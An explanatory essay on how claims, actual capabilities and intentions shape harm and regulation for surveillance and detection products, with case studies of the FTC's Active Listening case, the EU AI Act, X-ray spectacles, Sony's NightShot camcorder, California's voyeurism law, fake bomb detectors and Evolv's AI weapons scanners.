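# How harm and regulation change when a marketed AI capability becomes real

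## Claims, capabilities and intentions as triggers for regulation

Sellers of surveillance and imaging products promise to show what a person has not chosen to reveal, such as a body under clothing, a hidden weapon, a name or a private conversation. Many of these products never worked. Others worked as advertised, and some could do things that nobody had advertised. In a few cases, engineers eventually built all or nearly all of what earlier sellers had only pretended to offer. They used artificial intelligence (AI) in several of these cases.

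Whether the product works determines who it harms. A fake X-ray camera cheats its buyer, while a working one gives the buyer what he paid for and harms the person he points it at, who neither bought it nor agreed to its use.

From 2023, Cox Media Group (CMG), a media and marketing company in the US state of Georgia, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly found customers by analysing conversations that phones, televisions and smart speakers picked up. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, charged CMG with deception in 2026. Its complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, quotes the sales copy: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." According to the complaint, no device sent the service any voice data. The FTC alleges that CMG was instead reselling data brokers' email lists at a large markup, and that only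 a fraction of the addresses belonged to people near the client's business.

CMG and two smaller firms agreed to pay $930,000, which goes to the business customers. The people whose homes CMG had claimed to listen in on get nothing, which is reasonable because nobody had listened to them. But the FTC added that a working version would also have broken the law, because clicking through an app's mandatory terms does not amount to consent to such an invasive service. That would have been a different offence, and its victims would have been the people listened to rather than the business customers.

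### Whom a product harms, and which law applies

Two facts sort most cases: whether the seller claims the ability, and whether the product has it.

| | The product has the ability | The product lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The seller claims it | Example: a working X-ray camera. It harms the target, meaning the person whom the product watches, scans or depicts. Privacy law, criminal law and the law on unfair practices can apply. Deception law has no hold on a true claim. | Example: a fake X-ray camera, or Active Listening. It harms the buyer, and sometimes people who rely on the result or whom the product wrongly flags. Deception, warranty and fraud law serve the buyer. Product liability may serve the others. |
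| The seller does not claim it | Example: an ordinary camera that happens to see through some fabrics. It harms the target, and the maker may not have expected it. Rules about capability or about actual use can apply. | Example: a face recognition system into which police feed a pencil sketch. It harms whoever the police wrongly identify. The law reaches mainly the user, through due process or discrimination claims. |

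Deception law, the consumer-protection law against false or unsupported claims, is the usual remedy for buyers. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) defines a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it probably affects what people buy or do. The agency need not prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was actually deceived. Offering a product for sale already implies that it is fit for the purpose for which it is sold.

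Under the same statement, the FTC generally does not pursue boasts that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, though it once refused to excuse the words "electronic miracle" for a television antenna. It is also reluctant to act on claims about cheap, frequently bought goods that buyers can easily judge for themselves. When an advertisement is aimed at children, the agency considers how a reasonable child would understand it. These tests all concern the buyer and do not cover strangers whom the product photographs.

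*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) surveys other American remedies that reach further. Warranty law returns roughly the value of the sale, mostly to purchasers. Fraud is hard to prove because it requires a knowing misrepresentation on which the victim relied, but it can lead to punitive damages and criminal charges. Anyone injured by a defective product can bring a product liability claim, even if they did not buy it. At the time of the survey, however, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict, partly because courts doubted that software was a "product" at all. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that countervailing benefits do not outweigh. A practice can be unfair without a false claim, so this power can apply even to a product that works perfectly.

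### Three kinds of rule

A claim-based rule applies because of what someone says a product does. The charge against CMG is an example, because the company would have made no false claim about voice data if it had described the lists it sold as email lists.

A capability-based rule applies because of what a product can do, whatever anyone says about it. For example, *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which lists the law's definitions, ties "systemic risk" to general-purpose models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. It also defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can competently perform, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a developer cannot avoid the category by advertising modestly.

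An intent-based rule applies to a product because of the purpose for which someone makes, sells or uses it. Under the same article, AI counts as an emotion recognition system if its purpose is to work out what people feel or intend from their biometric data. That wording covers a system meant to do this, even if it fails or could never succeed, but not a system that could infer emotions if nobody built or offered it for that purpose.

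A single dispute can raise claims, capabilities and intentions as separate questions. In 2024 the FTC settled a case against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate fake customer reviews, with an order that banned the company from offering any review-writing service. In December 2025, under new leadership and citing President Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC set the order aside. It objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency now found that the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr made a deceptive statement, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know of deceptive use. These correspond fairly closely to claim, capability and intention, although "inherently deceptive" sets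 a much higher bar than "able to deceive". The Commission reached the two decisions under the same text of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which it had come to read differently.

The agency did not pull back from regulating claims in the same way. It said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* describes a later proposal to also treat undisclosed steering of a system's answers as deception.

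### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts many of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and one large group of these is classified by whether the intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and the "promotional or sales materials and statements". The rule is formally based on intention, but in practice the evidence of intention is largely what the provider has claimed, so a claim in a brochure can bring a product under stricter rules.

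Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider could not rely on a clause excluding high-risk uses if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promoted those uses (paragraph 12, quoted in *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*).

General-purpose systems are harder to classify because their sellers may not name a particular use. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines matter especially for systems that providers present as broadly applicable without clear limits. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, argues that users determine the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and may therefore take on a provider's obligations if the use is high-risk. On that reading, a maker that doesn't specify a use passes part of the legal burden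 to the customer. These arguments have not yet been tested in enforcement. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* says the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems that qualify as high-risk by the other route.

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a shop might buy cameras to count customers, and a manager might use them to follow one employee around. The provider never proposed this use but could have foreseen it. The concept brings unadvertised abilities partly within the law. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse, but the prospect of misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk.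 The Act's definition of "performance" also leaves out extra abilities, however striking, because it covers only the ability to achieve the intended purpose.

### Assuming that the product works

To apply a capability-based rule, someone has to find out what the product can do. Raji and colleagues argue that scholars and officials working on AI policy habitually skip this step, debating whether a system is fair, explainable or open to abuse while taking for granted that it works. They call this habit the functionality assumption. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, commonly check whether it selects protected groups at a sufficient rate but rarely check whether its scores predict job performance.

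To challenge the assumption, they reviewed a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them into four groups.

- Impossible tasks have no solution even in principle, such as reading criminality from a face, or lack the data that a solution would need. Predictive policing needs an accurate record of when and where crimes occur, and no such record exists.
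- Engineering failures come from bad design, careless implementation or missing safeguards. Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after throwing out two-thirds of its records as unusable.
- Post-deployment failures appear when conditions change, when someone attacks the system, or when users do something that the designers had not planned for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches.
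- Communication failures are false or misleading accounts of what a product does. ScaleFactor told investors and customers that its AI could replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

Only the last group consists of false claims as such, and the others show why the simple contrast between cheated buyer and exposed target needs correcting. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams for someone else, and classified 58% of 58,459 British tests as invalid. The Home Office, which had no expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 invalid tests, between about 340 and 10,000 accusations were wrong. A fake X-ray camera does little to the person in front of it, but a person can lose a visa or a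 job when an authority acts on the output of an unreliable detector.

The study drew on a collection of controversies that journalists had helped to compile, so it shows the many ways AI can fail but not how often it does. It also predates ChatGPT. Its description of fears about losing control of AI as "extremely premature" was a judgement about the systems of 2022, and carries little weight for the far more capable ones that followed. The advice to establish first whether a product works still holds, and it also has a legal advantage, because when AI doesn't work, "suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find."

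Critics, like customers, can mistakenly accept a seller's account of what a product can do, and call its powers terrifying rather than marvellous. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay and defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* repeats the definition. One of Vinsel's examples, as Raji and colleagues report it, is research on disinformation that credited recommendation algorithms with the power to steer purchases and votes. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that came to symbolise such fears, assigned individuals personality scores that were "barely better than chance".

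Criti-hype gives the seller free advertising and also diverts attention. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's later complaint that researchers prefer fashionable emerging technologies to the ones already hurting people. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, sees a tactical danger for campaigners in debating whether an emotion detector is biased, because the debate lends credibility to the idea that it detects emotions.

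The charge of criti-hype is easy to overuse. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extends it to warnings of AI catastrophe because the people who issue them are often selling something. That is a reason to check a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. A critic who accurately describes a real ability is not engaged in criti-hype, even if the seller likes the publicity. Regulators who get used to dismissing inflated claims may also dismiss a true one.

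### Acting early or late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that societies face a dilemma over when to control a technology. While it is young, they can change it easily but do not know its effects well enough to say what should change. Once the effects are plain, firms, users and other technologies depend on it, a dependence he called entrenchment, and control is slow and expensive. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that he never specified where "early" ends and "late" begins, and that he went on to criticise the dilemma and propose ways of keeping technologies controllable. Few readers seem to have taken up this later work. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite the dilemma more often than they engage deeply with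 his arguments.

Experience since 1980 has been better than the most pessimistic view would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. When regulators already understood a pollutant, they could deal with new machines that emitted it. They struggled more when the mechanism of harm was newly discovered, as with ozone-depleting chemicals, or when the harm depended on how people chose to use a versatile tool. The article counts AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different things and a rule can easily cover too much and too little at once.

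When a product has a history of false advertising, people can understand the harm it would do before a working version exists. Advertisements for a fake X-ray camera, for example, show what a real one would be used for, which makes the harm to the person in the picture clear. The usual excuse for late regulation, that the effects were unforeseeable, is therefore weaker here than for most inventions. It may still be uncertain whether the product works yet, and after a long run of fakes, people learn to assume that it doesn't.

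### What each trigger predicts

If the public and officials react to claims, their reactions should start with the advertisement and fade when the seller withdraws it. If they react to capability, their reactions should start when someone demonstrates that the product works. If they react to intention, their reactions should vary with the apparent motives of makers and users, even when the product is the same. Four situations let us tell these possibilities apart.

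| Situation | If reactions follow claims | If reactions follow capability | If reactions follow intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller advertises an invasive ability that the product lacks | Alarm on behalf of targets, and action against the seller | Complaints from cheated buyers, little concern for targets | Condemnation of the seller for wanting to sell such a thing |
| A product has an invasive ability that nobody advertised | Little reaction until someone markets it | Reaction as soon as someone demonstrates it | Leniency towards the maker, action against abusive users |
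| A seller rewrites the advertising and leaves the product alone | Pressure falls | Pressure continues | The result depends on whether anyone believes the new wording |
| A product improves sharply under the same advertising | No change | Sharp increase | No change unless the uses change |

Two things complicate the test. First, people react to the ability they believe a product has, so the date of a convincing demonstration or rumour can matter more than the date the engineering succeeded. Second, the public and the authorities may respond to different things. Newspapers can print a frightening claim the same day, while an agency can use only its statutory powers. An agency limited to deception law will act on claims even if all its officials are worried about capability.

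## X-ray spectacles and Sony's infrared camcorder

From the 1960s, American children could send a dollar to a mail-order company for spectacles that supposedly showed the bones in a hand or the body under a dress. The spectacles did neither. In 1998 Sony learned that some of its video cameras, when fitted with a cheap filter, could film slightly through certain fabrics, an ability the company had never advertised.

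### How the spectacles work

Wilk's *The Secrets of X-Ray Spex* dates the first US patent to 1906. The product became famous only after 1964, when the novelty dealer Harold von Braunhut began marketing it widely. The frames hold discs of printed cardboard instead of lenses. Each disc has a small hole in the middle, and in the original version a piece of feather sits across the hole between two layers of card.

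Kirk Demarais, a historian of mail-order novelties, explains in Collectors Weekly's *Sea-Monkeys and X-Ray Spex* (2012) that the veins of the feather lie so close together that light diffracts, or bends, as it passes between them. The wearer then sees two slightly offset images of everything.

Suppose a finger is 16 millimetres wide and its two images are 6 millimetres apart. The images overlap in the middle 10 millimetres, which look dark because the finger blocks the background in both. On each side is a paler strip, 6 millimetres wide, where one image shows the finger and the other shows the bright background. According to the educational site cs4fn, the wearer's brain takes the dark core for bone, or for graphite if the object is a pencil. A woman in a dress seems to have a darker figure inside a faint outline. Even a sausage would seem to contain a bone, because the effect depends on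 the object's outline, not its contents.

### Why the law left them alone

The sellers made it fairly clear that the spectacles were for ogling women. One advertisement, as a columnist remembers it in Up & Coming Weekly's *Childhood Dreams Damaged*, showed a man leering at a woman as lightning came out of his glasses. The copy also mentioned egg yolks and pencil leads, but Dunning (2015), in *The Science of X-Ray Specs and Sea Monkeys*, doubts that any buyer cared about those.

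The same advertisements contained a disclaimer of sorts. The columnist's version promised "a hilarious optical illusion", and Lifehacker Australia found the word "illusory" in others, though some advertisements were too small for a clear caveat. Google Patents lists a patent for a later design, *Optical device for simulating optical images*, whose title also indicates that the effect was simulated. An adult reading carefully would have known that the spectacles produced an illusion, but a child looking at the picture probably would not.

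American officials could act against this kind of selling. In the year the spectacles went on mass sale, the Federal Trade Commission (1964) objected to a toy advertiser whose exaggerated claims had led families to expect things the toys could not do. The Post Office could cut off a fraudulent seller's mail, which would put a mail-order seller out of business. Because this penalty was so severe, a Supreme Court ruling quoted at a 1960s hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives had limited it to cases with clear proof of actual fraud. By the time of *United States v. Outpost Dev. Corp* (1973), a federal court case in California, the statute required only "false representations".

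The Postal Service did pursue other mail-order goods. According to Lifehacker Australia, it declared a "bust developer" a mail fraud in 1966, and the litigation lasted until 1981. The length of that case may help explain why the Postal Service seems not to have pursued X-ray spectacles. Each buyer lost $1.25, including postage, and complaining would have meant admitting to an official or a parent that he had tried to see through someone's clothes. The spectacles also resemble the cheap, easily judged goods that the FTC later said it was reluctant to pursue.

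The women whom buyers hoped to look at had no legal complaint, because nobody saw anything. There is also little sign that the public was alarmed on their behalf. This is consistent with people reacting to what a product can actually do, but it is weak evidence, because few adults believed the claim. When Demarais was in first grade, he asked his father for the spectacles, and his father told him that most of the things in those advertisements were a rip-off.

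### How a night-vision camera recorded through cloth

Sony sold its Handycam camcorders with a mode called NightShot, for filming sleeping babies or nocturnal animals. Human eyes respond to light with wavelengths of up to about 700 nanometres. The silicon sensor in a camcorder also responds to near-infrared light, just beyond red, up to roughly 1,000 nanometres. Manufacturers normally put a filter over the sensor to block infrared, which distorts colours. NightShot moved that filter aside and lit the scene with a small infrared lamp.

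Sunlight contains a lot of near-infrared. Some of it passes through thin cloth, bounces off skin or underwear, and comes back out. Visible light can do the same, which is why a wet white shirt is revealing. But manufacturers choose dyes for how they absorb visible light, and many of those dyes absorb much less infrared. So a swimsuit that looks solid black may be partly transparent to the sensor. Thick or loose fabric scatters the light and ruins the picture.

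In daylight, visible light reflecting off the outer surface of the cloth swamps the faint infrared image, so the user had to add a filter that blocked visible light and let infrared through. Scientific American explains that the picture then showed the sun's infrared reflected off objects. The camera did not detect body heat or use X-rays.

### The magazine report and Sony's response

In July 1998 *Takarajima*, a Japanese men's magazine, told its readers how to do this. The filter cost 1,000 yen, then less than £4, according to The Irish Times' *'See-through' camera modified*. The fact-checking site Snopes cites an Associated Press report that the magazine printed a dozen photographs of female models in wet and dry clothing of different colours.

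Sony said it first heard of the effect from the magazine. The Irish Times quoted a spokesman as saying, "We never imagined such a use would be possible." The company's engineers reproduced the pictures, but only in what a spokeswoman called "very special circumstances", which depended on the daylight, the distance, and the colour, texture and thickness of the clothing. On 12 August Sony announced that it had halted shipments. Reuters' *Sony's camera a little too candid* (1998) reported that people in swimsuits could look "almost naked".

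Two days later, CNNfn's *Sony's naked cam scam?* (1998) reported a test with B&H, a large New York camera dealer. The camera showed nothing the naked eye could not see, even in bright sunlight with the special filter. The New York Times, which Snopes also quotes, wrote in December that the story had "only the tiniest grain of truth".

The failed test does not refute the magazine, because the effect depends heavily on fabric and light and will often fail to appear. Sony's own admission is better evidence, since the company had good reason to deny the story if it could. Phil Petescia, then Handycam's marketing manager, later told Snopes that he had bought every black bathing suit at a Macy's in New Jersey for testing. He said the cameras could record through thin black clothing if the wearer had white underwear or very light skin. Sony also dropped a television commercial in which someone creeps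 up in the dark on an amorous cat and dog, because the company felt it was too risky.

Steve Uhrig, who ran a surveillance equipment firm, told the Washington Post that the effect was "the same illusion as X-ray specs". He was right that buyers would be disappointed, but the two devices work differently. The feather in X-ray specs makes any object appear to have a dark core, whereas the camera recorded light that had reached the body and come back, so its picture, though poor, showed the person. Sound & Vision's *Sony Modifies Handycam; Too Revealing, Say Execs* also began with the comic-book spectacles but drew the opposite lesson, that devices which see through clothing "are not hype". The article overstated what the camera could do, but it was right that the camera could record an image through clothing.

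A dealer in surveillance equipment told Wired that any television station or owner of a professional camcorder could already get the same result. Now ordinary families had the equipment too, and a popular magazine had published the instructions.

### The recall that never happened

Sony modified five models so that switching on NightShot in daylight would produce only a blank white screen. Petescia has confirmed that Sony did not recall the older cameras. CNNfn reported that roughly 400,000 of them had already been shipped to the United States.

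By the 2020s, posts on Reddit, X and TikTok claimed that Sony had recalled the cameras, with some putting the number at 700,000. One post from November 2023 had more than 1.3 million views. Snopes found no evidence of a recall. The story exaggerates both the camera's power and Sony's response. Sony added a safeguard to future cameras, which did not protect people from being filmed with the hundreds of thousands already in use.

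The fix also made the old cameras more desirable. CNNfn reported "the beginnings of a black market", with a camera that typically sold for $800 in shops priced at $2,500. Dealers said customers had not bought the camera for this purpose but were now asking a lot of questions.

Other sellers soon offered "X-ray" accessories for camcorders. In a physics mailing list thread about them titled *latest scam*, a contributor replied that the filter might well work, because the sensor responds to near-infrared. The word "scam" was therefore at least partly wrong, though it was a sensible first guess after decades of fake spectacles. *We're All Naked Under Our Clothes* (Dowbrigade, 2004) described an unexpected side effect of a night-vision attachment for Vodafone phones, made by a Tokyo developer that year. Prank phone apps that only simulated seeing through clothes came later.

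Sony's cameras had been on sale before July 1998 without fuss, and Sony's advertising did not change that month. The reaction began when the magazine *Takarajima* demonstrated the ability, which suggests that people were responding to what the camera could do rather than to Sony's claims. But *Takarajima* was also in effect advertising the camera, and some later reports exaggerated its abilities, so people may have been reacting partly to claims. Sony's innocent purpose also seems to have protected its reputation. The New York Times described the company as "only slightly embarrassed", while the scorn went to potential customers, with one man asking CNNfn "what kind of loser" would buy the camera.

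### California's ban on filming "under or through" clothing

Five months after Sony halted shipments, Dick Ackerman, a Republican member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 182, a bill to make it a crime to secretly film someone "under or through the clothing". The word "through" suggests the Handycam, but Ackerman's main concern was a simpler technique. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Would Ban Surreptitious Taping by 'Video Voyeurs'*, he showed reporters a small bag on a long strap that could carry a hidden camera beneath a woman's skirt. Police had caught a man who spent hours secretly taping women at Disneyland, but found no law against it. The article did not mention infrared.

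Ackerman did raise infrared filming with his colleagues. His explanation of the bill appears in a committee analysis of 2 March 1999, which the California Court of Appeal quoted in *People v. Johnson* (2015). He began with three incidents in Orange County, at Disneyland, a strawberry festival and a beach, where the people caught had escaped charges. He added that some people had found that infrared technology "acts as an 'x-ray' in normal light". He was repeating the newspapers' version of the story, without the filter or the thin fabric, and he named no victim. Lawmakers were therefore responding mainly to what people had already done with ordinary cameras, and secondarily to a reported capability.

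AB 182 restricts the use of concealed cameras "of any type". The prosecution must prove that the user meant to invade another person's privacy and to gratify sexual desire, in circumstances where that person could reasonably expect privacy. Ackerman preferred an intent-based rule because an earlier bill had failed after civil libertarians objected that it was too broad and could hamper news gathering. The law does not regulate the camera itself or its advertising, so selling an unmodified Handycam, or a filter for one, remained legal.

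The word "concealed" doesn't describe infrared filming well. A man with a Handycam on a beach can hold it in plain view instead of hiding it in a bag, because the people he films don't know what it records. Read strictly, the statute would not cover him. *Federal voyeurism law aimed at peeping Toms, not journalists* (2005), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports on a federal law that also concerned camera phones and hidden recorders, and applied only to people who intended to capture private images.

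### Who counts as an identifiable victim

AB 182 originally protected any person. A state Senate committee noticed that many of the "upskirt" pictures Ackerman had supplied as background showed only underwear. It asked whether a court could convict someone of invading privacy when nobody could identify the person in the picture. In June 1999 legislators amended the bill to require an "identifiable person" but did not define the phrase.

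The problem reached the Court of Appeal after Mylyn Johnson followed women around shops and stations in and near Los Angeles, filming under their skirts with his phone. A jury convicted him on twelve counts under the statute, but the videos for five of those counts did not show the woman's face. The prosecutor had told the jury that "identifiable" simply meant a human being, as opposed to a doll. Johnson's lawyer argued that the recording itself had to contain something that could reveal who the woman was.

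The court rejected both readings. It held that a victim is identifiable if it is reasonably probable that someone, including the victim herself, could identify or recognise her. Prosecutors need not find or name her, and they can use evidence from outside the recording, such as a shop's security footage. One woman had recognised herself in court from the first seconds of a video that did not show her face. Police had traced another through her daughter's school uniform.

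By this standard, the evidence was strong enough on all five counts. The court still reversed the five convictions because the trial judge had not explained the term and the jury might have accepted the prosecutor's definition. Prosecutors could try him again on those counts.

The judges acknowledged that their reading of the law would let some offensive filming go unpunished. They thought the legislature had meant to punish filming where the harm to a particular person was greatest, because she might be recognised or recognise herself and be humiliated. An infrared recording of a whole person at the beach, including her face, would meet this test far more easily than most of the pictures that had prompted the law.

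In 2018 a new bill, AB 324, at first proposed to drop the requirement. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 324* (2018), the bill's author complained that courts were demanding identification by a third party, which is not what *Johnson* had held. Legislators settled for writing the *Johnson* definition into the statute. The offence still did not cover a picture of a stranger's underwear if nothing in or around the picture could show who she was.

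## Fake bomb detectors and oversold AI weapons scanners

X-ray spectacles cost their buyers $1.25 and hurt nobody else. In the 2000s, governments paid thousands of pounds apiece for bomb detectors that could not detect anything, and soldiers relied on them at checkpoints. American schools later bought walk-through scanners advertised as using artificial intelligence. These scanners do find guns and knives, but they miss some and mistake many laptops for weapons.

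### An aerial on a hinge

Jim McCormick sold the ADE 651 through a company called ATSC, which he ran from a former dairy in Somerset. Gary Bolton sold the very similar GT200 through Global Technical, in Kent. Each device was a plastic handgrip with an aerial on a hinge. Neither had a battery. Static electricity from the user's body supposedly powered the device, and ATSC's trainers told Iraqi users to shuffle their feet. The operator inserted a card for the target substance, walked about, and watched for the aerial to swing towards it.

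According to its promotional material, the ADE 651 could find guns, drugs, truffles and human bodies up to a kilometre away, through walls and underwater. In a promotional video, McCormick said it could detect an elephant at 48 kilometres. In his brochures, Bolton claimed the GT200 had a range of 700 metres over land and up to 4,000 metres from an aircraft.

In January 2010 the BBC programme *Newsnight* had both products examined. A Cambridge computer scientist found that the ADE 651's card for TNT held only a shop anti-theft tag, worth two or three pence, and that the "card reader" was an empty plastic box. The GT200's card was a piece of paper between two sheets of card. Bolton replied that the lack of electronic parts did not mean the device failed to work as specified.

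The aerial did move, which helped convince people. It hung so loosely that a slight tilt of the wrist made it swing, and people make such movements without noticing when they expect something to happen. Psychologists call this the ideomotor effect, and it also explains dowsing rods. An operator who already suspected a car would probably see the aerial point at it.

### From golf balls to car bombs

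The design came from the United States. Wade Quattlebaum, a former used-car salesman in South Carolina, promoted a device for finding lost golf balls, then sold much the same device under the name Quadro Tracker, marketing it as a detector of drugs, explosives and weapons. Between 1993 and 1996 his company sold about 1,000 to police departments and school districts, for $400 to $8,000 each. The FBI declared the tracker a fake and obtained a permanent injunction against it in 1996, but a jury acquitted three of the company's principals of mail fraud in January 1997.

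The injunction applied only in the United States. Tufts University's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam* describes how Malcolm Stig Roe, who had worked with the American devices, moved to Britain and began working with Bolton, McCormick and a couple, Samuel and Joan Tree. The group later split up, and its members sold versions under different names. McCormick's first version was a relabelled golf-ball finder of a kind that had sold in America for $69.

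In his London sentencing remarks, *R -v- James McCormick*, Hone (2013) said each device cost less than $50 to make and sold for between $2,500 and $30,000. McCormick had sold more than 7,000 and admitted to sales of over $50 million. Across all brands, Tufts University counts at least 5,000 devices sold to Iraq, 1,400 to Thailand and 1,200 to Mexico, and says total sales were probably well over $100 million.

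Much of that money went back to the people who approved the purchases. The US inspector general for Iraqi reconstruction estimated that McCormick had spent 75% of his revenue on bribes. Major General Jihad al-Jabiri, who ran the Iraqi interior ministry's bomb-disposal directorate, defended the ADE 651 in public, saying, "Whether it's magic or scientific, what I care about is detecting bombs." He later went to prison for corruption.

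The bribes make it less clear that the buyers were cheated. View from LL2's *Fraud Charges (Finally!) Brought Against Gary Bolton, Jim McCormick* (2012), a legal blog post, argued that in most deals no one had deceived the buyers, because the officials who signed the contracts probably knew the devices were junk. That may be true of the officials who took bribes, but they were spending public money, and the men who had to use the devices had no part in the deal. Hone found that soldiers in Iraq and elsewhere had believed the devices worked.

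### What the blind tests found

Users often reported successes, so only a test in which the operator doesn't know where the target is could show whether the detectors worked. In a double-blind test, nobody else present knows the location either, so nobody can reveal it with a glance.

Thai government scientists tested the GT200 in early 2010. They hid 20 grams of C4, a military explosive, in one of four identical plastic boxes, and operators used the device to search for it. Random guessing would succeed in 5 of 20 attempts on average, and the operators succeeded in 4. Even this small test was enough to show that the GT200 was not a reliable detector, because a device that found the explosive just half the time would score 4 or lower in fewer than one such test in a hundred.

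A Mexican test in October 2011 also showed why users had faith in the GT200. Two physicists hid more than 1,600 amphetamine capsules and four bullets in one of eight cardboard boxes. In the first round, everyone could see which box it was, and the device pointed to it four times out of four. The chance of doing that by guessing is about 1 in 4,000. In the second round, nobody present knew the answer, and the device found the right box in 3 of 20 attempts, where guessing would average 2.5.

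Government officials should have expected these results. The Royal Engineers tested a version in 1999 and found it unreliable. Tufts University reports that Bolton then doctored letters to claim a recommendation. Home Office scientists reached a similar conclusion in 2001. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, found in 2002 that a predecessor called the MOLE did no better than chance. Meanwhile, British trade officials helped promote the devices abroad, and British soldiers demonstrated them at arms fairs.

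The tests did not persuade the heaviest users to stop. Thailand's prime minister halted purchases after the 2010 result, but the army chief refused to order his men to give up the GT200, saying that it worked even if science could not explain how. By contrast, the United Nations force in Lebanon bought five ADE 651s, and ATSC hoped to sell it another 80, but the force tested the devices for two days and found them unfit for purpose.

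### Deaths and wrongful arrests

At Iraqi checkpoints, the device often replaced physical searches of vehicles. A guard and a driver working for *The New York Times* took two AK-47 rifles through nine checkpoints undetected. At McCormick's trial, prosecutors said the bombs that hit the Iraqi foreign and justice ministries had passed through checkpoints equipped with his product.

It is impossible to say how many people died as a result. Hone accepted that nobody could prove that the device had caused a particular death, partly because the checkpoints also had other detection equipment, but he concluded that the fraud had "in all probability materially contributed to causing death and injury". Some Thai cases are easier to trace. On 6 October 2009, security forces scanned a car outside a hotel in Su-ngai Kolok with a GT200 and declared it safe. It exploded, killing one person and injuring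 20. A deputy interior minister blamed the failure on the operator's nerves. On 19 October, a motorcycle bomb injured 26 people in Yala, again after a negative scan.

The devices also pointed at innocent people. Iraqi police officers noticed that most of the drivers they stopped were wearing perfume. In southern Thailand, where the army was fighting separatists, security forces detained hundreds of people based on GT200 readings, and Human Rights Watch said that many of them were tortured. In Mexico, police found marijuana on a bus and used a GT200 to single out one of the passengers. A judge freed him about eight months later.

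None of these people had bought anything, but armed officials acted on what the device appeared to show.

### The export order and the fraud trials

For years, the fake bomb detectors could be exported from Britain without a licence because the government classed them as non-military technology. Export licensing is designed to control goods that are dangerous when they work, so it did not cover devices whose danger was that they could not detect bombs.

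The government acted within days of the *Newsnight* broadcast. An order under the Export Control Act 2002, in force from 27 January 2010, banned the export to Iraq and Afghanistan of "electro-statically powered" equipment for detecting explosives. The ADE 651 neither ran on static electricity nor detected explosives, so the ban covered it only because its sellers said it did both. The order was in substance a claim-based rule, although officials adopted it because they had learned that the claim was false.

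The export ban covered only two countries because officials could impose it only where there was a risk of harm to "UK and other friendly forces", they said in a statement quoted in View from LL2. Risk to Thai and Mexican civilians did not meet that test, and sales to Thailand and Mexico continued.

Criminal law took longer but had no such geographical limit. British and American officers in Iraq had complained to police liaison staff, and Avon and Somerset Police investigated McCormick for 30 months before charging him in July 2012. The main charge, under section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, was making or supplying an article for use in fraud. The prosecution had to prove what he knew or intended, but not that he had deceived any particular general. The jury found that McCormick knew his devices did not work. On 2 May 2013 Hone sentenced him to ten years, the maximum, and said the sentencing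 guidelines were inadequate for such a case. Bolton received seven years that August.

Iraqi police kept using the wands. The prime minister did not order them to stop until July 2016, after another devastating bombing in Baghdad.

### How Evolv's scanner tells a gun from a laptop

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company founded after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, sells a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express, which does contain a working sensor. Ferguson (2024) writes in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the machine uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry through it.

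Evolv's scanners use the same physics as an ordinary metal detector. A changing magnetic field creates small electric currents in any metal it meets, and sensors pick up the weak magnetic field those currents produce. The strength and pattern of this response depend on the amount, arrangement and type of metal. A basic metal detector sounds whenever the response is large enough. Evolv says its software uses machine learning to distinguish the response of a gun or knife from that of keys, a phone or a laptop.

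Some ordinary objects produce signals that resemble those of weapons, and some weapons produce faint ones. The customer therefore chooses a sensitivity setting, which in effect determines how closely a signal must resemble a weapon's to trigger an alert. A higher setting catches more knives and other weapons, but it also stops more students for their ring binders and slows the queue. Changing the setting doesn't improve this trade-off, though better sensors or software can.

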